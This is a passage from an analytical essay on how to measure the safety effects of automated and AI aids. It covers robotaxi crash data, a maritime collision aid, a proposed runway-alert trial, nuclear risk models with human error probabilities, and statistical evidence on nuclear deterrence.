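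Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied these methods to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo employees wrote it, so an independent check is more informative. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published one in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers judged from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. If the researchers had wrongly discarded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, the overall reduction would still be 36%. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4%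 more in Austin, where it had driven few miles.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from researchers who remain unconvinced. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car who could be hurt. This affects injury counts, but it can hardly explain a 93% fall in pedestrian injury crashes or an 82% fall in crashes with airbag deployments.

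Koopman also says companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because a new version could be much worse. He is right that past miles can't guarantee that the next version will be safe. But Waymo has driven more than half of its miles since reaching the 127 million that Zipper quotes, and the reduction in serious crashes has stayed above 90%, so the updates so far do not seem to have undone the benefit.

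Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that remote staff help Waymo's cars, to an extent the company has not fully disclosed. Including their help is correct when estimating an average effect, because the staff are part of the system being compared. It would be an error for Waymo to keep relying on the old figures if it later had fewer staff per car.

Waymo cars have been in too few fatal crashes to compare their death rate with the national one. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, notes that they had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. At the national rate, 1.6 deaths would be expected over that distance, so two fatal crashes don't show that Waymo's rate is different. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because crashes often involve several vehicles. The national figure spreads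 each death over the miles of all the vehicles involved, while the Waymo figure counts the whole death against Waymo's miles. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

Waymo is compared with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or tired and may have an old car. A sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat. But if Waymo were no safer than the average driver, unrecorded differences would have to make human driving on those streets look 5.6 times as dangerous as it is. That seems very unlikely, so the evidence for fewer injury crashes is strong even without random assignment. This evidence does not extend to other robotaxis. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not miles driven, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors do not voluntarily disclose their mileage.

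### How one crash outweighed Cruise's average

*Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, from Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, reports that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had 64.9 crashes per million miles, based on 5.6 million miles driven between 2016 and 2018. Cruise estimated that its own cars had 65% fewer collisions, 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury and 94% fewer in which they were mainly to blame, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*.

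These figures were less reliable than they looked. The last one assumes that human drivers are mainly to blame for half of their collisions. If the estimates cover Cruise's first million driverless miles, the 74% reduction is based on about three collisions where 12 were expected, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 95%.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. A human driver would probably have remained stopped, so the dragging was an injury induced by the automation. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

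Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, treat this as a case in which one visible harm overrode a considerable net benefit. They illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers for an AI component that helps doctors read scans. Among 1,000 patients, it leads doctors to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. Reviewers investigate missed cancers but seldom correct diagnoses, so they trace 80% of the misses it caused to the software, but only 1% of the extra detections. On average, the hospital learns of eight of these misses and 0.25 of a detection. The aid raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 on the researchers' scale, but blame and lawsuits reduce the hospital's net value to 0.15, so it would do better without the aid.

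Cruise fits this account only partly. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresented safety information among the grounds for the suspension, alongside the cars' performance. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the company had not disclosed full details of the collision. This also matters for the average, because the company supplied the data behind it. Mathews (2024), in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, reports that General Motors later justified ending its funding by citing the time and money the business would need and growing competition.

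A single crash can also justify a pause when it exposes a fault that every car in the fleet shares. Once engineers have fixed the fault, the crash is a poor reason to abandon the system permanently, unless the system's average safety record was already doubtful. Cruise's was doubtful because it was based on about three relevant collisions.

### A 52% fall in close encounters at sea

Orca AI sells a navigation aid that helps ships' crews notice and prioritise other vessels. In April 2026 it published a study with NorthStandard, a mutual insurer of shipowners. MarineLink's *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of AI on Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that 139 ships sailed 10.8 million nautical miles, and that serious close encounters fell by 52% over 12 months. The researchers defined these encounters by how near two ships would pass, how soon, which collision rules applied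 and how dense the traffic was.

The 52% fall is from months 1 to 3 after installation to months 10 to 12. All the ships had the aid in both periods, so the study doesn't compare operation with and without it. The figure leaves out any benefit it had from the first day. If crews were distracted while learning to use the aid, the first months were unusually bad and the later fall is partly a recovery.

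MarineLink describes no comparison group, so other changes could also explain the fall. For any one ship, the two periods come at different times of year, with different weather and daylight. Ships may also have changed their routes. For example, suppose ships have 10 close encounters per 10,000 miles in crowded waters and one in open sea. If the share of miles sailed in crowded waters dropped from half to a quarter, the overall rate would drop from 5.5 to 3.25, a fall of 41% with no improvement in either kind of water. With a real improvement of 20% in both, the fall would be 53%.

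The regional results support this concern. Close encounters fell by 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and by 18% in the China Sea and the Sea of Japan. For the total to fall by 52%, either close encounters in other waters must have fallen by more than 52% or the mix of routes must have changed. The supplier also has an interest in a favourable result. The insurer's interest is more mixed, since it would lose money by trusting an aid that doesn't prevent collisions.

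The study is weak evidence that the aid works, though the aid may well be useful. Better data may already exist, because large ships broadcast their position and speed. Analysts could use that data to identify the same kinds of encounters in the year before installation and among similar ships that never had the aid. A shipping company that plans to equip its whole fleet could also choose the order of installation at random.

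### A trial of runway-collision alerts

On 12 March 2026, an Air Canada jet at New York's JFK airport began to cross a runway as another airliner was landing on it, and a controller stopped it in time. Gadget's *AI tool takes on airport chaos* uses the incident to introduce World2Rules, a research system from Carnegie Mellon University. The system learns readable safety rules from crash reports and two years of recorded ground movements at 42 American airports, then applies them to forecasts of where aircraft will go. It recognised potential collisions 23.6% more accurately than a purely neural system, but this result tests only the aid itself. The JFK controller needed no help, so an earlier alert might not have changed the outcome.

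A trial could use such a system at the same number of airports. The airport is the natural unit of assignment, because controllers at one tower share habits and would remember the alerts on shifts without them. Sending the alerts only to the tower limits spillover through pilots, who fly between airports. Any rule-based alerts an airport already has should stay on throughout, so that the trial measures what the AI component adds.

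The software would run at all 42 airports from the first day, but with its alerts off. Every three months, a lottery would choose seven airports, a mix of busy and quiet ones, to turn the alerts on.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airports with alerts on | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 | 42 |
| Airports with silent alerts | 42 | 35 | 28 | 21 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

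Collisions are the outcome of interest but are far too rare to compare, so the trial needs a surrogate, such as severe conflicts. A severe conflict could be defined as two aircraft, or an aircraft and a vehicle, coming within a set distance while one of them is moving at take-off or landing speed. A separate program with fixed rules should find these conflicts in the radar and position records, so that better reporting or a software update can't change the count. The program must measure how close the aircraft actually came, because a count of predicted collisions wouldn't distinguish conflicts that the alert resolved from those it didn't. Analysts should also record the distances and count the landings and take-offs that crews abandon because of an alert.

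The analysis would fit this model:

log(expected conflicts) = log(aircraft movements) + airport term + quarter term + θ × alert

Here "alert" is 1 if the lottery had switched the airport's alerts on and 0 otherwise, and e^θ is the risk ratio. The airport term removes lasting differences between airports, and the quarter term removes changes that affect all airports, such as a new training campaign.

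These corrections roughly triple the number of severe conflicts the trial needs. If an alert reduces severe conflicts by 30%, two equal groups that otherwise differed only by chance would need about 250 conflicts between them for 80% power. In the layout above, the airport and quarter terms remove about two thirds of the information, so the trial needs roughly 750. It would reach that number in its 21 months if each airport had about one severe conflict a month without alerts. The trial needs more if conflicts cluster more than the Poisson distribution predicts. The distance that defines a severe conflict has to be wide enough to produce this many conflicts, but widening it weakens the link to real collisions, which simulation would then have to establish.

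Running the software silently also lets analysts know whether it detected each conflict, even when nobody heard the alert. After the switch, conflicts that the software detects should become rarer, while those it misses should stay as common as before. If the missed conflicts increase, controllers have probably begun to rely on the software. The trial could then separate some of the benefit from automation bias, which would be impossible with only the total number of conflicts.

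The supplier should not change the software during the trial except to correct a dangerous fault, and the analysts should then report the results for each version. An independent board would apply a stopping rule that everybody had agreed in advance:

- If an alert leads somebody to create a severe conflict, all airports return to silent running until engineers have found the cause.
- If the 95% interval for the risk ratio lies entirely above 1 after the fourth or the sixth quarter, the trial ends.
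- The trial doesn't stop early for benefit, because every airport gets the alerts within 18 months anyway.

A collision that the alerts failed to prevent would lead to a review but would not by itself end the trial. Agreeing on this beforehand makes it less likely that one conspicuous accident decides the outcome, as nearly happened with Cruise.

### What aviation regulators ask for in 2026

No aviation authority appears to require such a trial. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. As of September, it had not yet responded to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and Unmanned Airspace reports that it is limited for now to supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Developers would have to provide evidence on AI assurance, human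 factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also lists transparency, human oversight and safety assurance throughout the system's life.

A second proposal will apply this framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the rules on air traffic management, ground equipment and aerodromes among those it may amend, so specific requirements for a runway alert will probably have to wait until then. In the meantime, EASA deals with AI components case by case. According to EASA's AI roadmap, the agency already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product whose technology the ordinary rules did not foresee. The second concept paper covers "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers chose the data and trained the model properly, and whether users can understand the output.

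The FAA has a roadmap for AI safety, but it does not bind applicants. An AI component on an American aircraft has to meet the general airworthiness rules, which require the applicant to show by analysis and testing that dangerous failures are sufficiently improbable.

In both the United States and Europe, the evidence mainly covers how developers built and tested the component and how people will use it, not whether accidents fell afterwards. The FAA could change this for control tower equipment without a new rule, because it buys and runs the systems at large American airports itself and has to install them at some airports before others.

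## Nuclear plants: computing the change in risk from models and control-room experiments

A runway trial could record enough severe conflicts in under two years, but no trial could do the same for reactor accidents. Engineers most want to avoid core damage, in which the fuel loses its cooling and gets hot enough to melt or break up. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, together wrecked five reactor cores. They involved a stuck valve that operators did not notice, a test on an unstable reactor, and a tsunami, so they are of little use for estimating the average effect of any aid.

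The United States has 95 operating commercial reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* (the NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission). If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year, the fleet would average one case about every 1,050 years. As with aircraft, showing that an aid had halved this rate would require about 49 cases without the aid and 25 with it. The fleet would take about 100,000 years to have that many.

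### Replacing the count with a model

Analysts deal with this problem through probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps that are common enough to study separately. They start with a list of initiating events, such as a failed pump or a loss of power from the grid. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever equipment or people can succeed or fail. Every path through the tree ends either safely or in core damage.

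Analysts assign a probability to each branch. For equipment, they calculate it with a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to failures of valves, motors and power supplies. For people, they use a human error probability, the chance that operators will fail at a particular task. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path. The sum over all paths that end in core damage is the core damage frequency, usually stated per reactor-year.

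Suppose a cooling pump fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operators must then start a second pump, and they fail to do so 1% of the time. If they fail, an automatic backup should take over, but it fails once in 1,000 attempts.

| What happens after the pump fails | Times per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Operators start the second pump | 0.099 | Safe |
| Operators fail, backup works | 0.000999 | Safe |
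| Operators fail, backup fails | 0.000001 | Core damage |

The core damage frequency from this event is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 per million reactor-years. That rate is too low to observe directly, but 95 reactors would have nine or ten of these pump failures a year, and routine tests would show how often the backup fails. Operators would fail in a real event only about once a decade across the whole fleet, so their failure probability, which a decision aid is supposed to change, is the hardest of the three to measure.

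Suppose an aid halves the operators' failures, from 1% to 0.5%. This prevents 0.5 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. But suppose the aid also gives misleading advice in one pump failure in a hundred, or 0.001 events a year. The operators fail in half of those events, and the backup fails as often as before. This adds 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.5 accidents per million reactor-years, so the aid makes the plant no safer overall.

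The calculation covers only one initiating event. If the plant's total core damage frequency is 20 per million reactor-years, even an aid that never misled anybody would reduce it by only 2.5%.

### How much extra risk the regulator accepts

American plants use the same kind of model when they want to change their licensing basis, the requirements and commitments under which they operate. In a 2018 guide, the NRC sets out how it responds to a calculated change in core damage frequency:

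| Change per million reactor-years | NRC's normal response |
|---|---|
| Decrease | The change meets the guideline |
| Increase of less than 1 | It considers the change, usually without needing the plant's total |
| Increase of 1 to 10 | It considers the change only if the plant's total is below 100 |
| Increase of more than 10 | It would not normally consider the change |

The guide has a second set of limits, ten times lower, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early. The NRC describes all these numbers as indicative, because the models behind them are approximate.

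These limits are for deciding how much extra risk is tolerable, so an aid can meet them without reducing accidents. If the aid in the example misled operators twice as often, it would add 1 per million and prevent 0.5. Core damage from this event would become 50% more frequent, but the increase would still fall in the NRC's smallest category.

The NRC also expects plants to preserve defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that do not all depend on the same thing. A change should not significantly increase human errors or create important new tasks that people cannot be shown to perform reliably. An AI component could fall short of this expectation even if its calculated effect on core damage was very small.

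The 2018 revision was still the latest in the NRC's list of guides in April 2026, but the NRC is working on additional risk metrics. In August it published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and accepted comments until 21 September.

### How often operators fail with an aid

Small errors in the estimated human error probability can change whether the aid appears to reduce accidents. If operators alone fail 3% of the time instead of 1%, halving their failures prevents 1.5 accidents per million reactor-years, three times as many as the misleading advice adds. If they fail only 0.3% of the time, the aid prevents 0.15 and still adds 0.5, so it makes accidents more likely. A better crew leaves fewer accidents for the aid to prevent, but the aid's mistakes may do as much harm as before.

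Researchers can stage emergencies in a simulator, but they would need about 4,900 runs with the aid and 4,900 without it to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Analysts more often rely on published tables and expert judgement. THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method from 1983, lists basic error probabilities for tasks such as reading a gauge and adjusts them for conditions such as stress. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that early methods like this were meant for analogue control rooms and that the traditional methods have not kept up with digital ones.

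The NRC has similar concerns about its own evidence. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues write that much of the basis for the NRC's control-room guidance comes from other fields, such as aviation and defence. They also identify gaps in the data on errors of commission and on dependency, where one failure makes another more likely. Both gaps matter a great deal for an aid that sometimes gives wrong advice.

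THERP has a formula for dependency. If p is the usual chance that somebody fails at a task, the formula raises it when an earlier task has already failed. Analysts choose one of five levels. The table applies them to the example, treating the aid's bad advice as the earlier failure and using p = 0.01:

| Dependence | Formula | Operators fail after bad advice | Net change in core damage, per million reactor-years |
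|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 1% | −0.49 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | −0.44 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | −0.35 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 51% | about 0 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | +0.50 |

The choice of dependence level determines whether the calculation shows that the aid helps, and there is little evidence to guide that choice. THERP's formulas describe links between human tasks, and it is unclear how well they fit a person working with an AI component. The students in Skitka's flight experiment followed about 65% of wrong instructions, which would be worse than "high" dependence, but they were not reactor operators.

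Bad advice from the aid could also lead operators to interfere with the backup. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because a misleading gauge made them think the reactor had too much water. Suppose such interference makes the backup fail in a tenth of the cases where the aid misleads operators, instead of a thousandth. The advice then adds 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 per million reactor-years. This is fifty times the original risk from the event and five times the increase the NRC would normally consider.

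### When every channel has the same fault

Nuclear plants have several channels do the same job to protect against equipment failure. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If 5% of each channel's failures also disable the other, both fail about once in 20,000 demands, or about 50 times as often.

Software makes this problem worse because two channels running the same program contain the same mistakes. An input that makes one fail will usually make the other fail too, and adding a third copy does not help. The Knight and Leveson experiment showed that having separate teams write the programs helps less than one might hope.

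The AP1000, an American reactor design, has a separate system that can shut down the reactor and start safety equipment if the main protection system fails. In *PSA Application in the Diverse Actuation System Design*, Zhan and Zhang (2016) compared core damage frequencies from a risk assessment to decide which of the main system's functions this backup needed. The same method could identify where an AI component most needs a conventional backup. But it requires the probability that the AI component and the other safeguards fail together, and there is no established way to calculate it. Two copies of a trained model fail on the same inputs, and two models trained separately on the same plant's data may also have many failures in common.

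Analysts can account for some uncertainty by giving an input a range of values and computing a range of results. The NRC warns that this is not enough when experts disagree about how to model something, such as human performance or shared failures. It also says that analysts cannot yet explicitly assess how an organisation's management affects the risk. If a plant with a new aid cut its operators' training, the computed core damage frequency might not change.

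### Control-room experiments with students

Many of the experiments that could supply better numbers use students, who are easier to recruit than licensed operators. Watkins and colleagues tested computerised procedures on students who had never operated a nuclear plant. A program displayed the steps for handling a total loss of alternating-current power, assessed the plant's state at each step and recommended an answer. The program was scripted rather than AI-based, and the researchers made it wrong on roughly one step in ten.

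In the first of the two experiments, 45 participants each worked through 25 steps under two arrangements. They responded in 7.3 seconds on average when the program went ahead unless they stopped it, and in 8.8 seconds when they had to approve each recommendation. They also felt more time pressure under the first arrangement. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the faster responses were safe.

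The second experiment had 31 participants and 45 steps, and it did measure accuracy. The students had to approve or reject every recommendation.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Changing the plant's power output | 97% |
| Checking that equipment is in the right state | 94% |
| Operating a control | 92% |
| Watching a gauge for five minutes | 83% |

These averages combine steps with good and bad advice, but they give some idea of how students handled the bad advice. The program was wrong on 2 of the 17 checking steps, so a student who always agreed with it would have scored 88%. The students made about one mistake in the 17 steps. Even if all their mistakes were on the two steps with wrong recommendations, they would still have caught about half of the wrong recommendations. On the 20 power-change steps, where they only had to compare a number with a limit, they caught at least 73%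 of the wrong recommendations.

That is somewhat better than the example's assumption that half of the misled crews fail. But bad advice in a real plant may be harder to spot than a suggestion to exceed a stated limit. Both experiments also lacked a group that worked without the program, so they cannot show whether it prevents more errors than it causes.

In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues compared operation with and without an aid, using graduate students as reactor operators. Their rule-based aid helped the students find the right procedure for an abnormal event, and reduced both their errors and the time they took. This is useful evidence that such aids can work, although we can infer little from it about how often experienced crews would make the same errors.

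Other experiments measure errors with one control-room design but do not compare it with another. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports 22 errors in 518 tasks, or 4.25%. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.7% to 6.4%. Individual rates ranged from 2.33% (one error in 43 tasks) to 6.98% (three in 43), a difference that may be mostly luck. Participants sometimes confused almost identical labels, such as "0 KBE DW101" and "0 KBE DW001". An aid that highlights the right label could prevent such slips, but they are very different from misdiagnosing an accident.

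Experiments with no errors are easy to overinterpret. *InSight-R* (2025) and *AutoGraph* (2025) both describe six graduate students who followed procedures on a reactor simulator and ticked off each step on a card. None of them skipped a step, and both papers conclude that the card was effective. InSight-R had five scenarios of four to seven steps, so six students would have completed between 120 and 210 steps. By the rule of three, the true rate of skipped steps could be as high as 2.5% if they completed 120 steps, or 1.4% if they completed 210. There was also no comparison group without the card, so the students might have skipped no steps even without it.

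### What experienced operators add

Students may not perform like operators who have trained on a plant for years. *ATIM* (2026) compared students and experienced operators on the same kind of task, checking values on a digital display. Its purpose was to predict how long operators take, but a similar comparison of errors would help analysts decide when they can use students' results.

Student and expert data differ most clearly on the trade-off described earlier, in which more automation helps in routine work but makes people worse at taking over when it fails. Most of the evidence for this trade-off came from students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find it among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator.

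Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind the original finding, argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation and its measures did not properly test for the trade-off. Expert operators could still be less vulnerable to it than students. But finding no effect is weak evidence unless the experiment could have detected one, so a plant should not assume that its crews are immune.

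Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared different degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task. "High automation" and the less automated "consensual operation" had the best combined results. This suggests that a plant could keep its operators involved without giving up much performance, at least in this task. The plant would need a separate test for rare failures of the automation.

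Training could supply the numbers used in risk models. American operators already practise emergencies in simulators, and Watkins and colleagues mention that an NRC database, SACADA, collects data from these sessions. If 400 crews each practised 20 suitable scenarios a year, with the aid switched on or off at random, they would complete the 9,800 runs needed to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% in about 15 months. If the aid gave deliberately wrong advice in one scenario in twenty, there would be up to 200 such cases a year with the aid on, enough to estimate how often crews follow bad advice to within about seven percentage points. That estimate would probably be somewhat too low, because crews might become more suspicious of the aid than in a real plant.

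### AI components and language models

There is much less evidence on AI components. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) finds that research on AI in this field has focused much more on building aids that might reduce human errors than on predicting those errors. A developer can therefore have a working aid but no human error probability to put into the plant's risk model.

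*Managing the unexpected* (2025), set in a simulated chemical plant, has one of the better designs for measuring an AI component's effect. It divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups with different kinds of support for handling alarms. One group had an AI decision support system, and another had none of the added support. But with only 23 people per group, the experiment can detect only large effects. Reliably detecting a drop in the failure rate from 40% without an aid to 20% with one would take about 80 people per group.

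Some researchers want the aid to estimate the risk of human error while it is running. Xiao and colleagues propose a system in which one component diagnoses the event from 33 plant measurements, another simulates what the operator is probably thinking and doing, and a language model helps estimate the chance of a mistake. If the estimated risk is too high, a "safety gate" prevents the system from acting without a person's approval. They tested the system on a reactor simulator and report that it can anticipate problems that the control-room display causes for operators.

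The gate is a sensible precaution, but it depends on a human error probability, the input that existing data support least. If the language model underestimates the risk after bad advice, the gate will stay open when closing it matters most. Checking the model's estimates independently would require many observed errors, and simulators have produced few.

Xiao and colleagues also cite figures in which the share of incidents caused by human error fell from 49% to 41% as control rooms became digital. This does not establish that people made fewer errors, because the share would also fall if other incidents increased. For example, if human error caused 49 of 100 incidents before the change and 49 of 120 afterwards, its share would fall from 49% to 41%.

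Language models for maintenance are closer to practical use. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, describe VIPER, a research tool that combines sensor data with work orders and condition reports to help engineers spot failing equipment. A chat interface would let engineers ask it questions in ordinary language, but it could also give them a made-up answer. The researchers reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI, and found that nobody had studied how the particular risks of nuclear plants affect trust in language models. In June 2025 they were still running experiments with university students and laboratory employees.

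### Scoring events that could have led to core damage

The NRC uses its risk models to score near misses at real plants. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts calculate either the probability that an event would have led to core damage or how much a fault increased the probability of core damage. Events that score at least 1 in a million generally count as precursors.

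In the earlier example, suppose the cooling pump fails and the operators start the second one correctly. Analysts still count the 1% chance that the operators would have failed, so the score is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. If the operators fail and the backup prevents core damage, the score is 1 in 1,000, which is the chance that the backup would also have failed. Analysts can also score a fault that caused no event. If the backup is broken for a month, the added probability of core damage is about 0.1 × 0.01 / 12, or 1 in 12,000.

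The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 event reports from American plants in 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 of them and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors. If all 24 were precursors, and an aid installed in half of the plants halved the number at those plants, it would take about four years to show the effect. But many precursors involve equipment failures that no control-room aid could have prevented. If only one in ten precursors depended on operators' decisions, it would take about 40 years to show that the aid had halved those.

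Adding up the scores instead of counting events would give more weight to serious events, but it could make an aid look effective when nobody had observed any benefit. If analysts believe that the aid halves operator error, they will enter a human error probability of 0.5% instead of 1%. The score for the pump failure then drops from 10 in a million to 5 in a million purely because of their assumption. To avoid this, they could use the same human error probability for every event and record separately whether operators failed and what the aid advised. Over many years, those records could at least show whether the assumption was badly wrong.

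### What plants use in 2026

Nuclear plants have used conventional computerised aids for years, but they seem to use AI components mainly for maintenance and paperwork. In 2024, for example, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use generative AI to search plant documents. AI systems that advise operators during emergencies still appear to be at the simulator stage, so there are no real accidents or precursors from which to judge them.

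In April 2026 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency published the results of an exercise on AI that monitors a plant in real time. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that regulators, plant operators and technologists discussed a hypothetical anomaly-detection system with a mock safety case. They thought the system could detect problems earlier and improve safety margins, but worried that workers would lose skills. They recommended strict limits to keep the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

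Where a mistake could have serious consequences, the participants wanted independent safeguards, such as a physics model or fixed rules that check the AI's output, because they concluded that being able to explain the output would not be enough. This fits the risk calculations above, because a separate check can stop an error even when the crew fails to notice it, which an explanation cannot do. The exercise did not measure how much safer such a system would be, and the participants regarded technical justification as an unsolved problem.

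AI may affect reactor safety sooner through the documents that regulators review. Nuclear News reports that the US Department of Energy has completed a demonstration in which an AI tool drafted a chapter of a licence application. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that reviewers who routinely see an AI system's output first may stop looking for what it has missed. Reviewers have months rather than minutes, so they have more chances to catch an error but also more time to get used to output that is nearly always right.

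Like Siddique, Stein recommends that reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's. Stein also recommends regular reviews with the AI switched off. If a regulator chose those reviews at random and planted a few known errors in the documents, it could measure how many errors its staff catch with and without the AI.

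## Whether deterrence prevents deaths, and how anyone could tell

With few accidents to study, engineers estimate a nuclear plant's risk from parts they can test, such as valves and trained crews. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains, so it depends on a decision inside a foreign government, which nobody can test. Missile-warning systems partly serve deterrence, because an enemy has less reason to strike if the other side would see the missiles coming and could fire back.

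A peaceful year between two rivals doesn't show whether deterrence prevented a war or neither side intended to start one, and there are usually no documents to settle the question. By contrast, when an F-16's computer pulls it out of a dive, the recording at least shows that the jet was heading for the ground.

### What eighty years of peace can show

The great powers have avoided another world war for about 80 years. By Bayes's rule, we should update on that peace by multiplying our prior odds that deterrence works by how many times as probable the peace is if deterrence works as if it doesn't.

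Suppose the yearly chance of a great-power war is 1% without deterrence and 0.2% with it. The probability of 80 peaceful years is then 0.99^80, or about 0.45, without deterrence and 0.998^80, or about 0.85, with it. The second figure is only 1.9 times the first. After 80 years of peace, someone who started 50% confident in deterrence should be 66% confident, and a sceptic who started at 20% should be at 32%. Multiplying the odds by 20 would take about 370 years of peace.

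The answer depends heavily on the assumed risk of war without deterrence. If that risk were 5% a year, the probability of 80 peaceful years would be 0.017, and observing them would multiply the odds that deterrence works by about 50. If the risk were 0.5% a year, it would multiply them by 1.3. People who disagree about nuclear deterrence often disagree about how dangerous the world after 1945 would have been without it, and the length of the peace cannot settle that.

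### Fewer wars can mean more deaths

Even if nuclear weapons prevent wars, they may not reduce deaths. Suppose that without them there is a 1% chance each year of a war that kills 50 million people, which averages 500,000 deaths a year. With them, the chance falls to 0.2%, but the war would kill 500 million, which averages a million deaths a year. Nuclear weapons would prevent four in five wars but double the expected deaths. In this example, they reduce expected deaths only if a nuclear war would kill fewer than 250 million people.

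The 0.2% has to include wars that nobody chose, such as one that starts with a false missile warning. History puts only a loose limit on this risk. After 80 years without a nuclear war, the 95% upper bound on the yearly probability is 3.7%. Steward's *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* names three crises in which nuclear war was a credible danger: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War in 1973 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. If each had the same chance of turning nuclear, the fact that none did is consistent, at the same 95% level, with any chance up to 63%.

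### Pairs of states with nuclear weapons

Political scientists have tried to get more data by counting each pair of states in each year as one observation, which turns a few decades of history into hundreds of thousands of cases. Rauchhaus (2009) used this method in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* and found that the odds of war are much lower when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars are more likely when only one has them.

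The estimated effect was too large to believe. According to Steward, non-nuclear pairs were estimated to be between 893,000 and 8.5 million times more likely to go to war than nuclear pairs. The data contained no war between two nuclear states, so the best-fitting odds of war for such pairs are zero and the ratio is infinite. Statisticians call this problem separation, and software that does not account for it may report an enormous number instead.

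Bell and Miller (2013) replicated the study and described the result as a computational error. In their own article, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they used a method that gives finite estimates even when one group has no wars. Steward reports their results, which the table converts so that a ratio below 1 means that nuclear pairs fight less:

| | Odds of war, nuclear pairs compared with non-nuclear pairs | 95% interval |
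|---|---|---|
| Kargil not counted as a war | 0.62 | 0.03 to 11 |
| Kargil counted as a war | 2.1 | 0.34 to 13 |

Indian and Pakistani forces fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. A conflict usually counts as a war if it kills at least 1,000 people in battle, and Steward says the classification of this one depends on about 100 deaths. Depending on that classification, the estimate is either a 38% reduction or a doubling, and neither is distinguishable from no effect.

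The intervals are wide because nuclear pairs are rare. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, count 44 of them between 1954 and 2010, with a combined 1,115 years of observation. Suppose similar pairs without nuclear weapons fight an average of one war per 2,000 years of observation. If nuclear weapons had no effect, the expected number of wars among the nuclear pairs would be 0.56, and there would be a 57% chance of no wars at all. The absence of war would be convincing evidence of deterrence only if the ordinary rate were at least about one war per 370 years of observation.

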